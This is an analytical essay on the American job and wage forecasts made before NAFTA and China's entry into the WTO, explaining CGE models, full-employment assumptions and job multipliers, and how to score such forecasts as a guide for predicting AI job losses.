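# Trade-liberalization forecasts and the prediction of AI job losses

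## What a job-loss forecast claims and how to score it

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most trade barriers between the United States, Canada and Mexico, starting in 1994. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Before each change, economists published estimates of its effect on American jobs and wages, which can now be checked against more than twenty years of data. Forecasts of job losses from artificial intelligence (AI) have no comparable record yet. Comparing the trade forecasts with what happened can therefore help show which assumptions fail in this kind of work and which hold up. A fair comparison has to start from what the forecasters estimated, which was usually narrower than how many people would be out of work.

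The United States opened trade talks with Mexico in 1991 and Canada joined them, according to the archived USTR page *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*. President George H. W. Bush signed the agreement in December 1992, Congress approved it in November 1993, and it took effect on January 1, 1994. The three governments removed some tariffs at once and most within 10 years, but the last took 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (2017). In 2000 Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, which ended the need to renew the existing low tariff rates on Chinese goods every year. China joined the WTO in December 2001. NAFTA's last tariff cuts came after that, so data from the 2000s reflect both episodes.

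### Displacement, net effects and exposure

Displacement is the loss of a job because imports or machines now do the work, whether or not the worker finds another job. The net employment effect of a change is the number of jobs it creates minus the number it eliminates, usually counted for a whole country. The wage effect is the change in what workers earn. Import exposure is how much import competition a place or industry faces, given what it produces. Researchers can measure it before anyone has lost a job, and it is not a count of losses.

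A small example shows how far these quantities can diverge. Suppose a country consists of two towns with 10,000 jobs each and the same average wage. One town makes furniture and the other makes machinery. The government drops its tariff on furniture, a trading partner drops its tariff on machinery, and some years later the figures look like this:

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change in average wage |
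|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture town | 10,000 | 8,000 | −6% |
| Machinery town | 10,000 | 12,000 | +4% |
| Whole country | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

Imports have displaced 2,000 furniture workers, and exports have created 2,000 jobs in machinery. An economist who forecast no net job loss and no change in the average wage was exactly right, but the furniture town has lost a fifth of its jobs, and the people who work there earn less than before. The totals also don't show who holds the new jobs. They would be the same if all 2,000 displaced workers had moved to the machinery town and taken those jobs, or if only 500 had and the other 1,500 jobs had gone to people there who had not been working.

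The fall in an industry's employment can differ from the number of workers dismissed. Arnold (1993), in *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA*, a review of 19 studies for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), pointed out that NAFTA would lower barriers slowly. Part of any decline would therefore come through attrition, as workers quit or retired and employers did not replace them.

### Conditional forecasts and the missing counterfactual

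Most of the trade estimates were conditional forecasts, which estimate what one change would do if everything else stayed fixed. Reinert and Roland-Holst (1991) wrote in *An Introduction to the ITC Computable General Equilibrium Model* that such models "do not attempt to forecast what actually will happen" after a policy change, because the models leave out many of the things that affect an economy.

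This makes the forecasts awkward to score. The change that anyone can observe has two parts:

*observed change = (outcome with the policy − outcome without it, in the same later year) + (outcome without the policy in the later year − outcome in the starting year)*

A conditional forecast concerns only the first bracket. Both brackets contain the counterfactual, the outcome without the policy, which nobody observes. An evaluator has to estimate it, so the verdict on the forecast is no more reliable than that estimate.

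Arnold described an early case of the mistake that follows from skipping this step. Modelers had predicted that Canada would gain from its 1989 free trade agreement with the United States. Both economies then went into recession, and some observers concluded that the models had been wrong. Arnold replied that most economists traced the recession to other causes and thought Canada would have done worse without the agreement. This reply is logically sound, but a forecaster could give it after any bad outcome, so it is convincing only when someone has measured the other causes separately.

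Within a year of NAFTA taking effect, Mexico devalued the peso, on December 20, 1994, and fell into a deep recession. In 1995 Mexican output fell 6.2 percent and US exports to Mexico fell 11 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA, Mexican Trade Policy, and U.S.-Mexico Trade*. Judged on that year alone, every forecast that exports would rise would have been wrong. The Congressional Research Service compares 1995 with 1982, when Mexican output shrank by only 0.6 percent but US exports to Mexico dropped 34 percent, and concludes that NAFTA cushioned the fall in exports by keeping Mexico from raising trade barriers. This probably gives NAFTA too much credit, since Mexico had already cut its highest tariff from 100 to 20 percent in the 1980s.

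Some studies estimate the counterfactual more carefully. An economist at the Dallas Fed estimated the long-run course of the peso, Mexican production and Mexico's other trade, then reran a model of US-Mexican trade without the unusual movements of the crisis. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects of NAFTA on U.S.-Mexican Trade* (2003) treats the exchange rate, the Mexican business cycle and crude oil imports as influences separate from the agreement. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that advises Congress on trade, examined tariff preferences industry by industry. It estimated that NAFTA's preferences accounted for a third of the growth in Mexico's share of US imports and 13 percent of the growth in US exports to Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). If the export estimate is roughly right, scoring a NAFTA forecast against the whole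 rise in US exports to Mexico would use a number more than seven times too large.

Technology and chance also affect the outcomes against which a forecast is scored. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, tested a standard model against several later trade agreements. Petroleum grew from 1.9 to 33.6 percent of US exports to Chile between 2002 and 2015 because of hydraulic fracturing, which had little to do with tariffs, so they left petroleum out of that comparison. The exclusion seems reasonable, but they chose it after seeing the data, and an evaluator who makes many such choices can make almost any forecast look right or wrong.

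Another approach is to add the known outside events to the original model and see whether its predictions improve. *A Primer on Static Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe and Kehoe, 1995) did this for Spain's entry into the European Community and found the predictions fairly accurate with those events included. But Kehoe and colleagues report that adding the tariff changes other countries actually made to the NAFTA models improved accuracy only slightly.

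### How a CGE model produces a forecast

Thirteen of the 19 studies in Arnold's review used a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which some authors call an applied general equilibrium model. A CGE model is a numerical model of a whole economy. The modeler fits it to one base year, then solves it again with the policy changed. Reinert and Roland-Holst explained the USITC's version with the example of a tariff on electric lamps.

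The work begins with a table of payments in the base year that lists what each industry buys from the others, what it pays to workers and owners of capital, and what households, governments and foreigners spend. The USITC's table for 1988 covered 487 industries. The analysts merged these into 13 for the lamp exercise, keeping lamps and their three main suppliers separate.

The modeler then writes rules for how households and firms behave. Households earn income from labor and capital and spend it on goods. Firms choose between labor and capital based on their relative cost and buy materials in fixed proportions. Buyers treat foreign and domestic lamps as similar but not identical, and the Armington elasticity measures how strongly they switch between the two when relative prices change.

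The modeler then calibrates the model by setting the remaining numbers so that the solved equations reproduce the base year. One year of data is not enough to estimate how people respond to a price change, so the modeler takes the elasticities from separate statistical work or from published studies. Because calibration makes the model match the base year, the match is not evidence that the model's responses are right.

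To model the policy, Reinert and Roland-Holst then doubled the lamp tariff from about 3 percent to 6 percent, and the computer found new prices and wages at which supply equaled demand in every market. The forecast is the difference between this solution and the original one. Lamp imports fell by nearly 2 percent, domestic lamp output rose by about a quarter of one percent, and the lamp industry gained 44 full-time jobs. The country overall was worse off by the equivalent of $8 million.

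### What the full-employment assumption does to a jobs figure

The headline of the lamp exercise doesn't show that job gains and losses across industries canceled out. Five of the 13 industries gained a total of 137 jobs, and seven lost a total of 136, with the largest loss in durable manufacturing. The totals had to cancel because Reinert and Roland-Holst had fixed the supply of labor, and the one-job difference is due to rounding.

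This is the full-employment assumption, the modeling rule that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. If *L*₁ to *L*₁₃ are the numbers of workers in the 13 industries and *L*\* is the fixed labor force, the rule is

*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*₁₃ = *L*\*

both before and after the policy change. The wage moves until the equation holds. The changes in employment therefore add up to zero for a lamp tariff, for NAFTA, or for a shock a hundred times as large. Arnold's tables for two of the NAFTA studies show the consequence plainly: tens of thousands of jobs lost in declining industries, and beneath them a national total of "0 by assumption".

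The USITC's model could also let the supply of labor rise and fall with the wage. Total employment can then change, but only because people choose to work more or less, and nobody looks for a job without finding one. Some NAFTA forecasters instead fixed the wage and let employment vary. Others multiplied the expected change in the trade balance by a set number of jobs per billion dollars, which amounts to much the same assumption. The forecast change in employment therefore depends largely on a choice made before the model runs.

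Arnold thought full employment was the right assumption for the United States. Arnold argued that these models describe the long run, when American wages adjust, and that the country had run large trade deficits at full employment in the mid-to-late 1980s. *Trade and Jobs*, a later critique of the models' record, calls the assumption unrealistic but says it is defensible for an economy that usually stays close to full employment. The experience of the 1980s counts against the idea that trade deficits must cause lasting national unemployment. It does not show how long a displaced worker waits for the next job, and a model that rules out unemployment cannot estimate that wait.

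Under full employment, a loss to workers as a group has to appear in wages, so the wage forecast deserves more attention than the jobs total. But wage forecasts for individual industries are fragile. In a version of the widely used Global Trade Analysis Project model, Yuan, Antonio and Butcher (2022) found that industry wage results could change in sign as well as size depending on the labor substitution elasticity, which the modeler has to supply.

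Ten of the NAFTA studies also left out the timing of adjustment. They used static models, which give a starting point and an end point many years later but no information about the path between them. Arnold noted that capital moves from shrinking to growing industries as old equipment wears out, which takes 10 to 20 years or more, while the models show a simple shift. *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe and Kehoe 1995) lists labor-force adjustment among the things that static models do not easily accommodate.

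### Five tests

A single verdict of right or wrong would run all these matters together. Five tests keep them apart.

- Size of the shock. Did trade change by as much as the forecasters expected, once an evaluator has removed the part that would have happened anyway? An error here can come from the policy inputs as well as from the model. The NAFTA studies in Arnold's review predate the release of the agreement's details, and data on barriers other than tariffs are poor, a limitation that the Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* also lists for a later agreement.

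- Pattern across industries. Did the industries that forecasters expected to grow or shrink do so? Kehoe and colleagues measure this with the correlation between predicted and actual growth in each industry's trade, giving more weight to industries that trade more. They start the clock two years before tariffs fall, because trade often moves once governments announce a deal. A correlation ignores scale. A forecaster who predicted exactly one-tenth of the true change in every industry would score a perfect 1, which is why the size of the shock needs a test of its own.

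- Outcomes by place. What happened to jobs and wages in the towns and regions that made the competing goods? Arnold's review largely set aside effects on individual states and regions, as did the economy-wide studies it covered. A forecaster who published no local numbers made no local error, but a policymaker in the furniture town would have learned little from the national average.

- Duration. How long did lower employment and lower pay last, for the workers and for the places? A static model has no answer to compare with the record, so the test falls on the belief that the transition would be short enough to leave out.

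- National total. Did the country end up with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had? If total employment held up, economists who had fixed it in advance earn no credit for foresight. If it fell for years because of the trade change, their assumption failed.

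## The NAFTA forecasts of 1991 to 1993

In November 1993, the month Congress voted on NAFTA, the Clinton administration promised a net gain of 200,000 American jobs. Ross Perot, who had run for president as an independent the year before, warned that 5.9 million jobs could move to Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *With NAFTA, Analysts See Winners, Losers* (1993) reported both figures and several in between. Most economic models produced estimates much closer to zero. Arnold's review, published that June, collected these estimates and showed where some of the larger numbers came from.

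| Forecaster | Forecast for US jobs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Bachrach and Mizrahi, for a business group | No net change; 29,800 jobs leave shrinking industries | CGE model with total employment fixed |
| Almon, for the Department of Labor | Net gain of 44,600 by 1995 | Macroeconomic model in which employment can change |
| Hufbauer and Schott | Net gain of 130,000 by 1995 | Trade surplus multiplied by 14,500 jobs per billion dollars |
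| Koechlin and Larudee | Net loss of up to 490,000 | Investment moves from the United States to Mexico |
| Economic Strategy Institute | Loss of 400,000 to 900,000 | Trade deficit multiplied by 30,000 jobs per billion dollars |
| Perot | 5.9 million at risk | Count of jobs that could move |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Perot's figure is the number of exposed jobs, not an estimate of how many would be lost. Koechlin and Larudee's study was not among the 19 that Arnold reviewed.

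### Small effects on the country as a whole

Five of the studies estimated NAFTA's effect on US gross domestic product (GDP), allowing for extra investment in Mexico. The estimates ranged from no change to an increase of about 0.3 percent, or $17 billion in the 1991 economy. Arnold expected a small effect because US trade barriers were already low, NAFTA would remove them slowly, and Mexico's economy was only about 4 percent the size of the US economy.

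Roland-Holst, Reinert and Shiells forecast much larger gains than other modelers did. They estimated that US GDP would rise by 1.34 percent, or by 2.07 percent under a different assumption about competition between firms. In the lower estimate, US employment rose by more than 1 percent, or well over a million jobs. They had fixed the American wage, so firms could expand by hiring unemployed people instead of drawing workers from other firms. They also assumed tighter nontariff barriers than other modelers did. And they started from 1988, before the US-Canada agreement took effect, so they attributed to NAFTA the effects of tariff cuts that were already under way.

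Most estimates were that real US wages would rise by between 0.01 and 0.6 percent. The largest predicted losses for low-paid workers came from a model in which Mexicans could move to the United States. Robinson and three co-authors estimated that removing all trade barriers would lead 238,000 people to move, lowering wages by 1.3 percent for rural US workers and 1.7 percent for unskilled urban US workers. When they assumed instead that farm trade would open only partly and that Mexico's capital stock would grow by 10 percent, the losses disappeared because fewer Mexicans left. Arnold thought they had probably exaggerated migration, since they assumed that people would keep moving until the ratio of American to Mexican wages returned to its original level.

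Edward Leamer, another economist in the survey, calculated that changes in world prices between 1972 and 1985 had cut the annual wages of unskilled workers by $465 and raised those of skilled workers by $1,919. He expected the same wage changes again over roughly the next 13 years if NAFTA passed. This was closer to a prediction of what workers would experience, which the conditional forecasts did not offer. Arnold pointed out that it was not an estimate of NAFTA's effect, because Leamer had not worked out what would happen without the agreement.

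The models' agreement that national effects would be small is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. The economist Barry Bosworth said at a 1992 conference that the models added little to what anyone could roughly calculate from the relative size of the two economies. Most of the modelers also left out the same things. Nearly all ignored effects on productivity growth, although Timothy Kehoe's preliminary calculations suggested that NAFTA could raise Mexican output per worker by more than 50 percent in 25 years. They also assumed that new foreign-owned factories in Mexico would be no more productive than existing ones. Only the Economic Strategy Institute assumed that the new factories would match American productivity levels, and Arnold, who rejected most of its study, thought this assumption was probably more accurate.

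### Disagreement about industries

Forecasters expected little change in most industries. Almon divided the economy into 71 sectors and predicted that none would lose more than 1 percent of its output. In Bachrach and Mizrahi's 44-sector model, only sugar would lose more than 1 percent. *A US-Mexico-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (Stern, Deardorff and Brown, 1992) used a CGE model with 29 sectors, two of which would lose more than 1 percent: electrical machinery (1.4 percent) and nonferrous metals (2.4 percent). Leaving aside the Economic Strategy Institute, the largest predicted loss in the survey was 5 percent of apparel output, from a study by Trela and Whalley that concentrated on import quotas.

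The forecasters disagreed about which industries would lose jobs. Apparel was an obvious candidate, since it depended on unskilled labor and protection from imports. Almon forecast a loss of 5,900 apparel jobs, and Bachrach and Mizrahi a loss of 4,400. Stern and colleagues forecast a gain of about 3,500. Their simulation covered tariffs but not quotas, the main barrier to Mexican clothing, and this probably explains much of the difference. Computers came third out of 53 industries in Almon's employment ranking and 41st out of 44 in Bachrach and Mizrahi's. Arnold concluded that one could learn little from the models about specific industries except that the effects would be small.

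All 19 studies also left out the possibility that quotas on clothing would end for Asia as well as Mexico. Governments were then negotiating the Uruguay Round, a worldwide trade agreement that was expected to phase out the Asian quotas. The amount of clothing Mexico would sell to Americans depended on whether its Asian competitors still faced them.

Arnold used three of the studies to calculate how many jobs would move from shrinking industries to growing ones. The totals were 29,800, 32,400 and 55,300, spread over many years and due in part to attrition. From 1981 to 1990, American employers permanently dismissed 1.5 million to 2.7 million workers a year. Even the largest forecast total was less than 4 percent of the dismissals in the year with the fewest.

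The comparison is sound, but it doesn't distinguish losses scattered across the country from losses concentrated in a few towns. In Stern and colleagues' results, electrical machinery alone accounted for about two-thirds of the jobs lost in shrinking industries. In Almon's, the largest share was in construction, which hardly competes with imports. The totals also exclude displacement within an industry, such as when one furniture company closes while another expands.

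Arnold also divided each study's gain in annual GDP, or a close equivalent, by its number of job shifts. The results were $342,000, $92,000 and $35,000 a year per job shift. He distrusted the highest figure, but even the lowest would be enough to compensate a displaced worker generously if the winners paid, though the models did not include any such payment.

### From a trade balance to a number of jobs

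Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, of the Institute for International Economics in Washington, did not build a model of the whole economy. They used 31 earlier episodes in which developing countries had opened their economies, and assumed that Mexico's exports would grow at the average rate those countries had achieved. They also assumed that Mexico would receive $12 billion a year in net foreign investment. Arnold reports enough of their numbers to reconstruct the jobs forecast:

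1. By 1995 Mexico's imports rise by $22.3 billion and its exports by $10.3 billion. The $12 billion difference matches the assumed investment.
2. The United States supplies 75 percent of the extra imports and buys 75 percent of the extra exports. Its sales to Mexico rise by $16.7 billion and its purchases by $7.7 billion, so its trade balance improves by $9 billion.
3. Each billion dollars of improvement creates 14,500 jobs, which gives about 130,000.

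The forecast is therefore close to a single multiplication:

*$12 billion of investment × 0.75 × 14,500 jobs per billion dollars ≈ 130,000 jobs*

Halving the assumed investment, and the trade gap with it, would have halved the jobs gain. Hufbauer and Schott also included in their estimate the effects of privatization and other reforms that Mexico was pursuing separately from NAFTA. By November 1993 their institute was forecasting a gain of about 171,000 jobs over two years, according to the Los Angeles Times.

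Clyde Prestowitz and colleagues at the Economic Strategy Institute used the same last step with different inputs. They assumed that 70 percent of the output from new Mexican factories would become additional American imports, and that Mexico's purchases from the United States would rise by only 2 percent of the increase in Mexican output. These assumptions virtually guarantee an American trade deficit. The projected deficit reached $13.5 billion by 1999 if foreign investment in Mexico kept growing at 10 percent a year, and $30 billion if investment grew twice as fast. At 30,000 jobs per billion dollars, those deficits imply losses of 405,000 and 900,000 jobs, which matches the published range.

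This calculation seems wrong because it multiplies the final deficit instead of the change in the trade balance. In the slower-growth case, the balance moves from a $5 billion surplus in the mid-1990s to the $13.5 billion deficit. Using that change of $18.5 billion would have given a loss of about 555,000 jobs.

The two groups' multipliers also differ by a factor of two. Hufbauer and Schott's surplus would have created 270,000 jobs under the Economic Strategy Institute's multiplier. Arnold objected to any fixed multiplier, even for the short term. The number of jobs depends on which industries gain or lose sales, since a billion dollars of clothing takes more labor to make than a billion dollars of cloth. A larger trade deficit must also come with lower saving or higher investment at home, and the extra spending on consumption or investment creates jobs that a multiplier leaves out if it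 counts only those lost to imports.

A surplus with Mexico is also not necessarily a gain for the whole country. Hufbauer and Schott assumed no change in American trade with the rest of the world. Arnold thought the overall US trade balance would barely change, because NAFTA would have little effect on American saving or investment. If that is right, a weaker trade balance with other countries would have offset most of the gain from trade with Mexico, including most of the jobs.

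### Why investment in Mexico could mean gains or losses

Hufbauer and Schott, Prestowitz and colleagues, and Koechlin and Larudee all expected investment to flow into Mexico. They reached opposite conclusions about American jobs because they made different assumptions about what the investment would do.

The optimistic case starts from an accounting identity:

*trade balance = national saving − national investment*

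If investment in Mexico rises by more than Mexican saving, Mexico has to import more than it exports, and foreign investors pay the difference. Much of what it would buy is machinery, which American companies were well placed to sell, so the inflow of money produces an American surplus with Mexico. In a macroeconomic model by Adams, Alanis and del Rio, included in the survey, NAFTA improved Mexico's external balance by $1.72 billion without extra foreign investment and worsened it by $7.16 billion with it.

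Rudiger Dornbusch of MIT testified to the Senate Finance Committee that the United States could gain as many as 150,000 jobs in five years, assuming that Mexico ran a trade deficit of 2 percent of its national output. *Fast Track Fast Shuffle*, a critique of the case for the agreement, quotes this estimate but rejects it, arguing that the export boom it assumed was unlikely. The disagreement was about an assumption, so repeating the calculation could not settle it.

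Prestowitz and colleagues considered what would happen once the factories were running and shipping goods north. Arnold thought their conclusion was most likely wrong because it ignored the saving-investment identity. But some of the standard models also pointed toward a long-run American deficit with Mexico. When Bachrach and Mizrahi simulated an economy with the new Mexican capital already in place, the US balance with Mexico worsened by 2.8 percent of total trade, compared with 0.24 percent without the extra capital. The balance worsens because Mexico eventually has to export more to pay investors a return.

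Whether the trade forecast was positive or negative therefore depended partly on the date. Arnold expected heavy investment to last a long time, possibly several decades, and judged the forecasts on that basis. This was a reasonable view of how poor countries develop, but he assumed that foreign investors would stay confident in Mexico, and the peso crisis soon interrupted the inflow of investment.

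Koechlin and Larudee treated investment in Mexico as investment that the United States would lose, along with the jobs it would have supported. Arnold accepted that some of the money would come at the expense of American investment but expected the effect to be minor, because the sums were small next to total US investment and any rise in American interest rates would attract replacement funds from abroad. This is a good argument about the national total, but it applies less to a town whose factory moves, since the replacement funds could go anywhere.

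The Center for Immigration Studies' *The Implications of the North American Free Trade Agreement for Workers* criticized two studies that the Bush administration had relied on because they assumed full employment and no shift of investment. It argued that NAFTA was more about investment than trade. The criticism of the investment assumption is fair, and Arnold's review supports it. Investment had a larger effect on Mexican GDP than lower tariffs did in the models that included both, yet most modelers chose the amount of investment themselves.

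Some participants in the public debate also presented models that assumed no change in total employment as predicting job gains. The administration claimed that 21 of 23 studies predicted more jobs created than lost, according to the Los Angeles Times. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, wrote in *North American Free Trade Agreement* (1993) that general equilibrium models generally projected small gains for the United States, including growth in employment. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Arnold's tables, which show that most general equilibrium models covering the American labor market held total employment fixed.

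### Forecasts by state and occupation

Stern and colleagues, whose study was in Arnold's survey, broke their forecasts down by occupation, region and state. They also calculated measures of labor-market dislocation and the wages workers would lose because of it, and reviewed the programs available to help those workers. The survey included only their national and industry results, including the 55,300 job shifts and a rise in average real wages of about 0.1 percent. It also reported that allowing for migration from Mexico significantly increased the number of workers who would have to find new jobs.

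Breaking a national forecast down by place does not correct it if the industry numbers are too small. Stern and colleagues expected employment in electrical machinery to fall by 1.36 percent. If a county had a fifth of its jobs in that industry, and every plant in the country shrank at the same rate, the county would lose about 0.27 percent of its jobs (0.2 × 1.36 percent), before counting gains in other industries. An official reading that figure would have had little reason to prepare for a plant closing.

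Broad industry categories hide further differences. Joe Wells III, whose company in Newell, West Virginia, had made plates and bowls for 122 years, told the Los Angeles Times that without a 35 percent tariff, competitors would build plants in Mexico and drive the company out of business or across the border. In Stern and colleagues' model, clay tableware would most likely fall under nonmetal mineral products, where they forecast a gain of 390 jobs. Both forecasts could be right, because a category that also covers products such as cement can grow while its potteries close.

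Members of Congress wanted to know how NAFTA would affect their own districts, and at least one collected the information himself. Lewis Payne, a Virginia Democrat, called each company in his district to ask whether it was likely to move to Mexico. He found that they planned to sell there instead. A hotel-furniture maker in Martinsville told him it would keep production in town if NAFTA passed and move it to Mexico if the agreement failed. Payne decided to vote for NAFTA. His survey had the local detail that the national models lacked, but companies had reasons to tell a congressman what suited them. Their relocation plans were also a poor guide to which companies would lose customers to imports.

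### Warnings about displaced workers

Some official forecasts were more cautious about workers than one would expect from the national totals. Two months before the vote, GAO warned Congress that job losses were likely in some industries, particularly among low-skilled workers. It added that competition with lower-paid Mexican workers could reduce the real earnings of unskilled Americans. GAO still thought trade liberalization served the country's overall interests, and noted that many economists expected production to move to Mexico with or without NAFTA.

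GAO also doubted that the government was ready to help. Trade Adjustment Assistance served workers who had lost their jobs because of imports, and another federal program served workers displaced for any reason. In 1992 GAO had found that help arrived late and that the services were limited and often did not fit individual workers' needs. Other analysts estimated that the two programs reached only one-fifth of the people who might have qualified. They could not tell whether this was because the programs lacked money or because workers thought they were not worth using.

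This was a serious qualification to the forecasts. In a CGE model, workers move from shrinking industries to growing ones at no cost, but evidence available in 1993 already suggested that many displaced workers would get little help in making that move. GAO urged Congress to set up an effective and well-funded program to help them if it approved NAFTA.

In August 1992, President Bush proposed a new $2 billion program, with $335 million reserved for workers displaced by NAFTA and another $335 million if needed. Congress chose a smaller program in the law that put NAFTA into effect, authorizing up to $30 million a year for training, along with job-search services and allowances. GAO recorded its recommendation as implemented. If the 55,300 job shifts in Stern and colleagues' forecast had been spread evenly over ten years and every worker had enrolled, the training money would have come to about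 $5,400 per person, or $540 if ten times as many workers had been displaced.

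## The forecasts for China's entry into the WTO

Unlike NAFTA, China's entry into the WTO did not require the United States to cut its own tariffs. Rosen's *China and the World Trade Organization* (1999) pointed out that the United States had charged Chinese goods its normal tariffs since 1980 and would continue to. Most of the policy changes were China's, so the main official forecast, the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999), largely estimated how lower Chinese tariffs would affect the American economy. It estimated that US GDP and wages would change by less than 0.05 percent. In the same year, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed the agreement, forecast a loss of 607,000 American jobs by 2002.

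### China's tariff offer in a CGE model

The US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the president, requested the official study in December 1998 and later asked for an analysis of the tariff cuts China offered in April 1999. The US International Trade Commission used a CGE model of the world economy with 14 regions and 40 industries. Its analysts took 1998 as the base year, lowered China's tariffs to the offered levels and left US tariffs unchanged. The Commission wrote that the outcome "cannot be viewed as a projection into the future".

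Like most of the NAFTA models, this one kept the labor force fixed and let workers change industries at no cost. The Trade Representative had asked for the effects on employment, but the table of national results covers wages, not jobs.

In the simulation, US GDP rose by $1.7 billion. Exports to China rose by 10.1 percent, or $2.7 billion, and imports from China by 6.9 percent, or $4.4 billion. American output of apparel fell by 1.2 percent and of footwear and leather by 1.9 percent, while cotton output rose by 2.4 percent. These figures include what the Commission called growth effects: extra investment in China and the higher productivity that Chinese firms would gain from importing advanced machinery. Without these effects, US GDP rose by only $0.3 billion and imports from China by 5.2 percent.

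In the model, US imports from China rose even though US tariffs stayed the same. Lower Chinese tariffs made foreign parts and machinery cheaper for Chinese firms, and workers moved from protected industries into ones that export. The United States bought about 21 percent of China's extra exports but supplied only about 7 percent of its extra imports, so the US trade deficit with China widened. Improved US balances with other countries offset the wider deficit.

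The Commission believed it had understated the benefits to the United States, because it lacked data on most Chinese barriers other than tariffs. It could measure those barriers for only 25 products, which made up about 30 percent of China's imports. When it added the removal of the measured barriers to a hypothetical 50 percent tariff cut, the estimated gain in US GDP roughly doubled.

### The end of clothing quotas

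China's entry did require one large change in American policy. Under a WTO agreement, importing countries had to end their quotas on textiles and clothing from other members by January 1, 2005, and China would qualify once it joined. The U.S. International Trade Commission studied this change separately, using a version of the model that ran year by year until 2010. It estimated that ending the quotas on China would raise the country's share of US apparel imports by about 18 percentage points, to more than 30 percent, while its share of textile imports would reach only about 11 percent. US GDP would be about $1.9 billion higher in 2006, a larger gain than from all of China's tariff cuts.

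The Commission said that limited data had prevented it from estimating the effects on American textile and apparel production or employment. It expected China to take sales mostly from other foreign suppliers, but warned that American apparel producers and workers would probably suffer too, mainly after 2004. China's share of imports is a poor measure of that loss, because a Chinese shirt that replaces a Mexican one doesn't eliminate an American apparel job. The number of jobs at risk depends on how much total imports rise. *Assessing the Implications of Merchandise Trade Liberalization in China's Accession to WTO* (2000), a paper for a World Bank roundtable, also listed clothing and textiles among the areas that needed more detailed analysis.

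The tariff simulation left out the quotas, which was a serious gap because they were the American apparel industry's main protection against Chinese clothing. The industry had nearly 700,000 workers in 1999. If employment had fallen in line with the simulation's 1.2 percent drop in output, about 8,400 of them would have lost their jobs.

### Forecasts of 607,000 and 817,000 lost jobs

The Economic Policy Institute's forecasts came from the economist Robert Scott. Scott (1999), in *China Can Wait*, assumed that imports from China would keep growing at their recent rate, adding more than $59 billion by 2002. He projected exports in the same way and added $5 billion for the effect of WTO entry, an estimate he took from Gary Hufbauer, one of the NAFTA forecasters. The bilateral deficit would then grow from $57 billion in 1998 to nearly $104 billion in 2002. He multiplied the increase by 13,000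 jobs per billion dollars:

*$46.7 billion × 13,000 ≈ 607,000 jobs*

The only effect of WTO entry in this calculation is $5 billion in additional exports. Without them, the forecast loss would have been 65,000 jobs larger, or about 672,000, so on these numbers China's entry would have saved American jobs. Scott did suggest that entry would help imports keep growing, but he did not estimate how fast they would grow if China stayed out.

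The 13,000 figure also came from Hufbauer, who had used it to estimate that up to 65,000 jobs would shift from the rest of the economy into export industries. Hufbauer noted that the United States was at full employment, so these would not be additional jobs. Scott replied that a rising trade deficit usually causes actual job losses when it reduces the demand for labor. Scott's point about displacement is reasonable, but Arnold's objection to the fixed multipliers in the NAFTA forecasts applies here too.

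A second forecast followed in February 2000. Scott, in *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal*, took the Commission's estimates that exports to China would rise by 10.1 percent and imports by 6.9 percent, and assumed that both increases would happen every year. Starting from $81 billion of imports and $13 billion of exports in 1999, the deficit in 2010 would be

*$81 billion × 1.069¹¹ − $13 billion × 1.101¹¹ ≈ $131 billion*

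This was about $63 billion more than in 1999, which he converted into a loss of 817,000 jobs, most of them presumably in manufacturing.

The calculation misuses the model, in which the changes happen only once. Applying the percentages once to the same trade figures increases the deficit by $4.3 billion, which implies a loss of about 56,000 jobs at 13,000 per billion dollars. The Commission's dollar estimates imply a loss of about 22,000 jobs. Scott acknowledged in a note that such long projections could not reliably predict trade and described his as an illustration. He also conceded that rising productivity would reduce the number of jobs lost per billion dollars, but the headline figure did not reflect either qualification.

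However, 6.9 percent a year was a cautious projection of Chinese trade. Imports from China had grown by about 25 percent a year since 1985, and they later grew much faster than Scott's second forecast assumed.

### The case for the agreement

The Clinton administration emphasized exports. President Clinton said that exports to China supported hundreds of thousands of American jobs and that the agreement could substantially increase that number. Kenneth Lieberthal, a White House adviser on Asia, predicted that the U.S. trade deficit with China would grow less with the agreement than without it, and would eventually shrink. His prediction conflicted with the Commission's estimate that China's tariff cuts would widen the deficit.

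Congress also asked how US exports might expand, and Hanrahan responded in February 2000 with *China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*. An answer to that question would not show which US factories might lose customers.

The Institute for International Economics, where Hufbauer worked, made the most detailed case for permanent normal trade relations. Hufbauer and Rosen (2000), in *American Access to China's Market*, estimated that China's entry would raise US exports to China by $5.4 billion and imports from China by $4.7 billion, slightly reducing the deficit, as Lieberthal had predicted. But only about $1.9 billion of the extra exports came from the Commission's estimate for tariffs. The rest came from rough allowances for other barriers and for services, including half of the sales that the US embassy in Beijing thought American service companies were losing. The predicted fall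 in the deficit depended on these allowances.

Hufbauer and Rosen also estimated the effect of the vote in Congress on permanent normal trade relations, which China did not need in order to join the WTO. If Congress refused, they expected the United States to lose more than half of the export gain, but imports from China to grow by about as much as if Congress had agreed. They reasoned that Chinese exports would rise because Chinese firms became more efficient, not because American barriers fell.

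Hufbauer and Rosen's import estimate did not account for the end of uncertainty over US tariffs. Those tariffs averaged 3.4 percent on Chinese goods in 1999 but would have jumped to 37 percent if Congress had revoked China's status, according to *The China Trade Shock and the ESG Performances of US firms* (2022). Yet in their legal argument, Hufbauer and Rosen wrote that China could claim the annual review cast doubt on its long-term access to the American market.

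They replied, correctly, that Scott had treated a one-time change as annual growth, and that China's bilateral surplus, by their measure, had grown from $9 billion in 1992 to $43 billion in 1999 while China was outside the WTO. Their argument that manufactured imports do not reduce American manufacturing output was weaker, and relied on a regression on 38 quarters of national data. The estimated effect of imports was close to zero relative to its margin of error, but the effect of exports was not statistically significant by the usual standard either. A national regression also cannot rule out heavy losses in particular industries.

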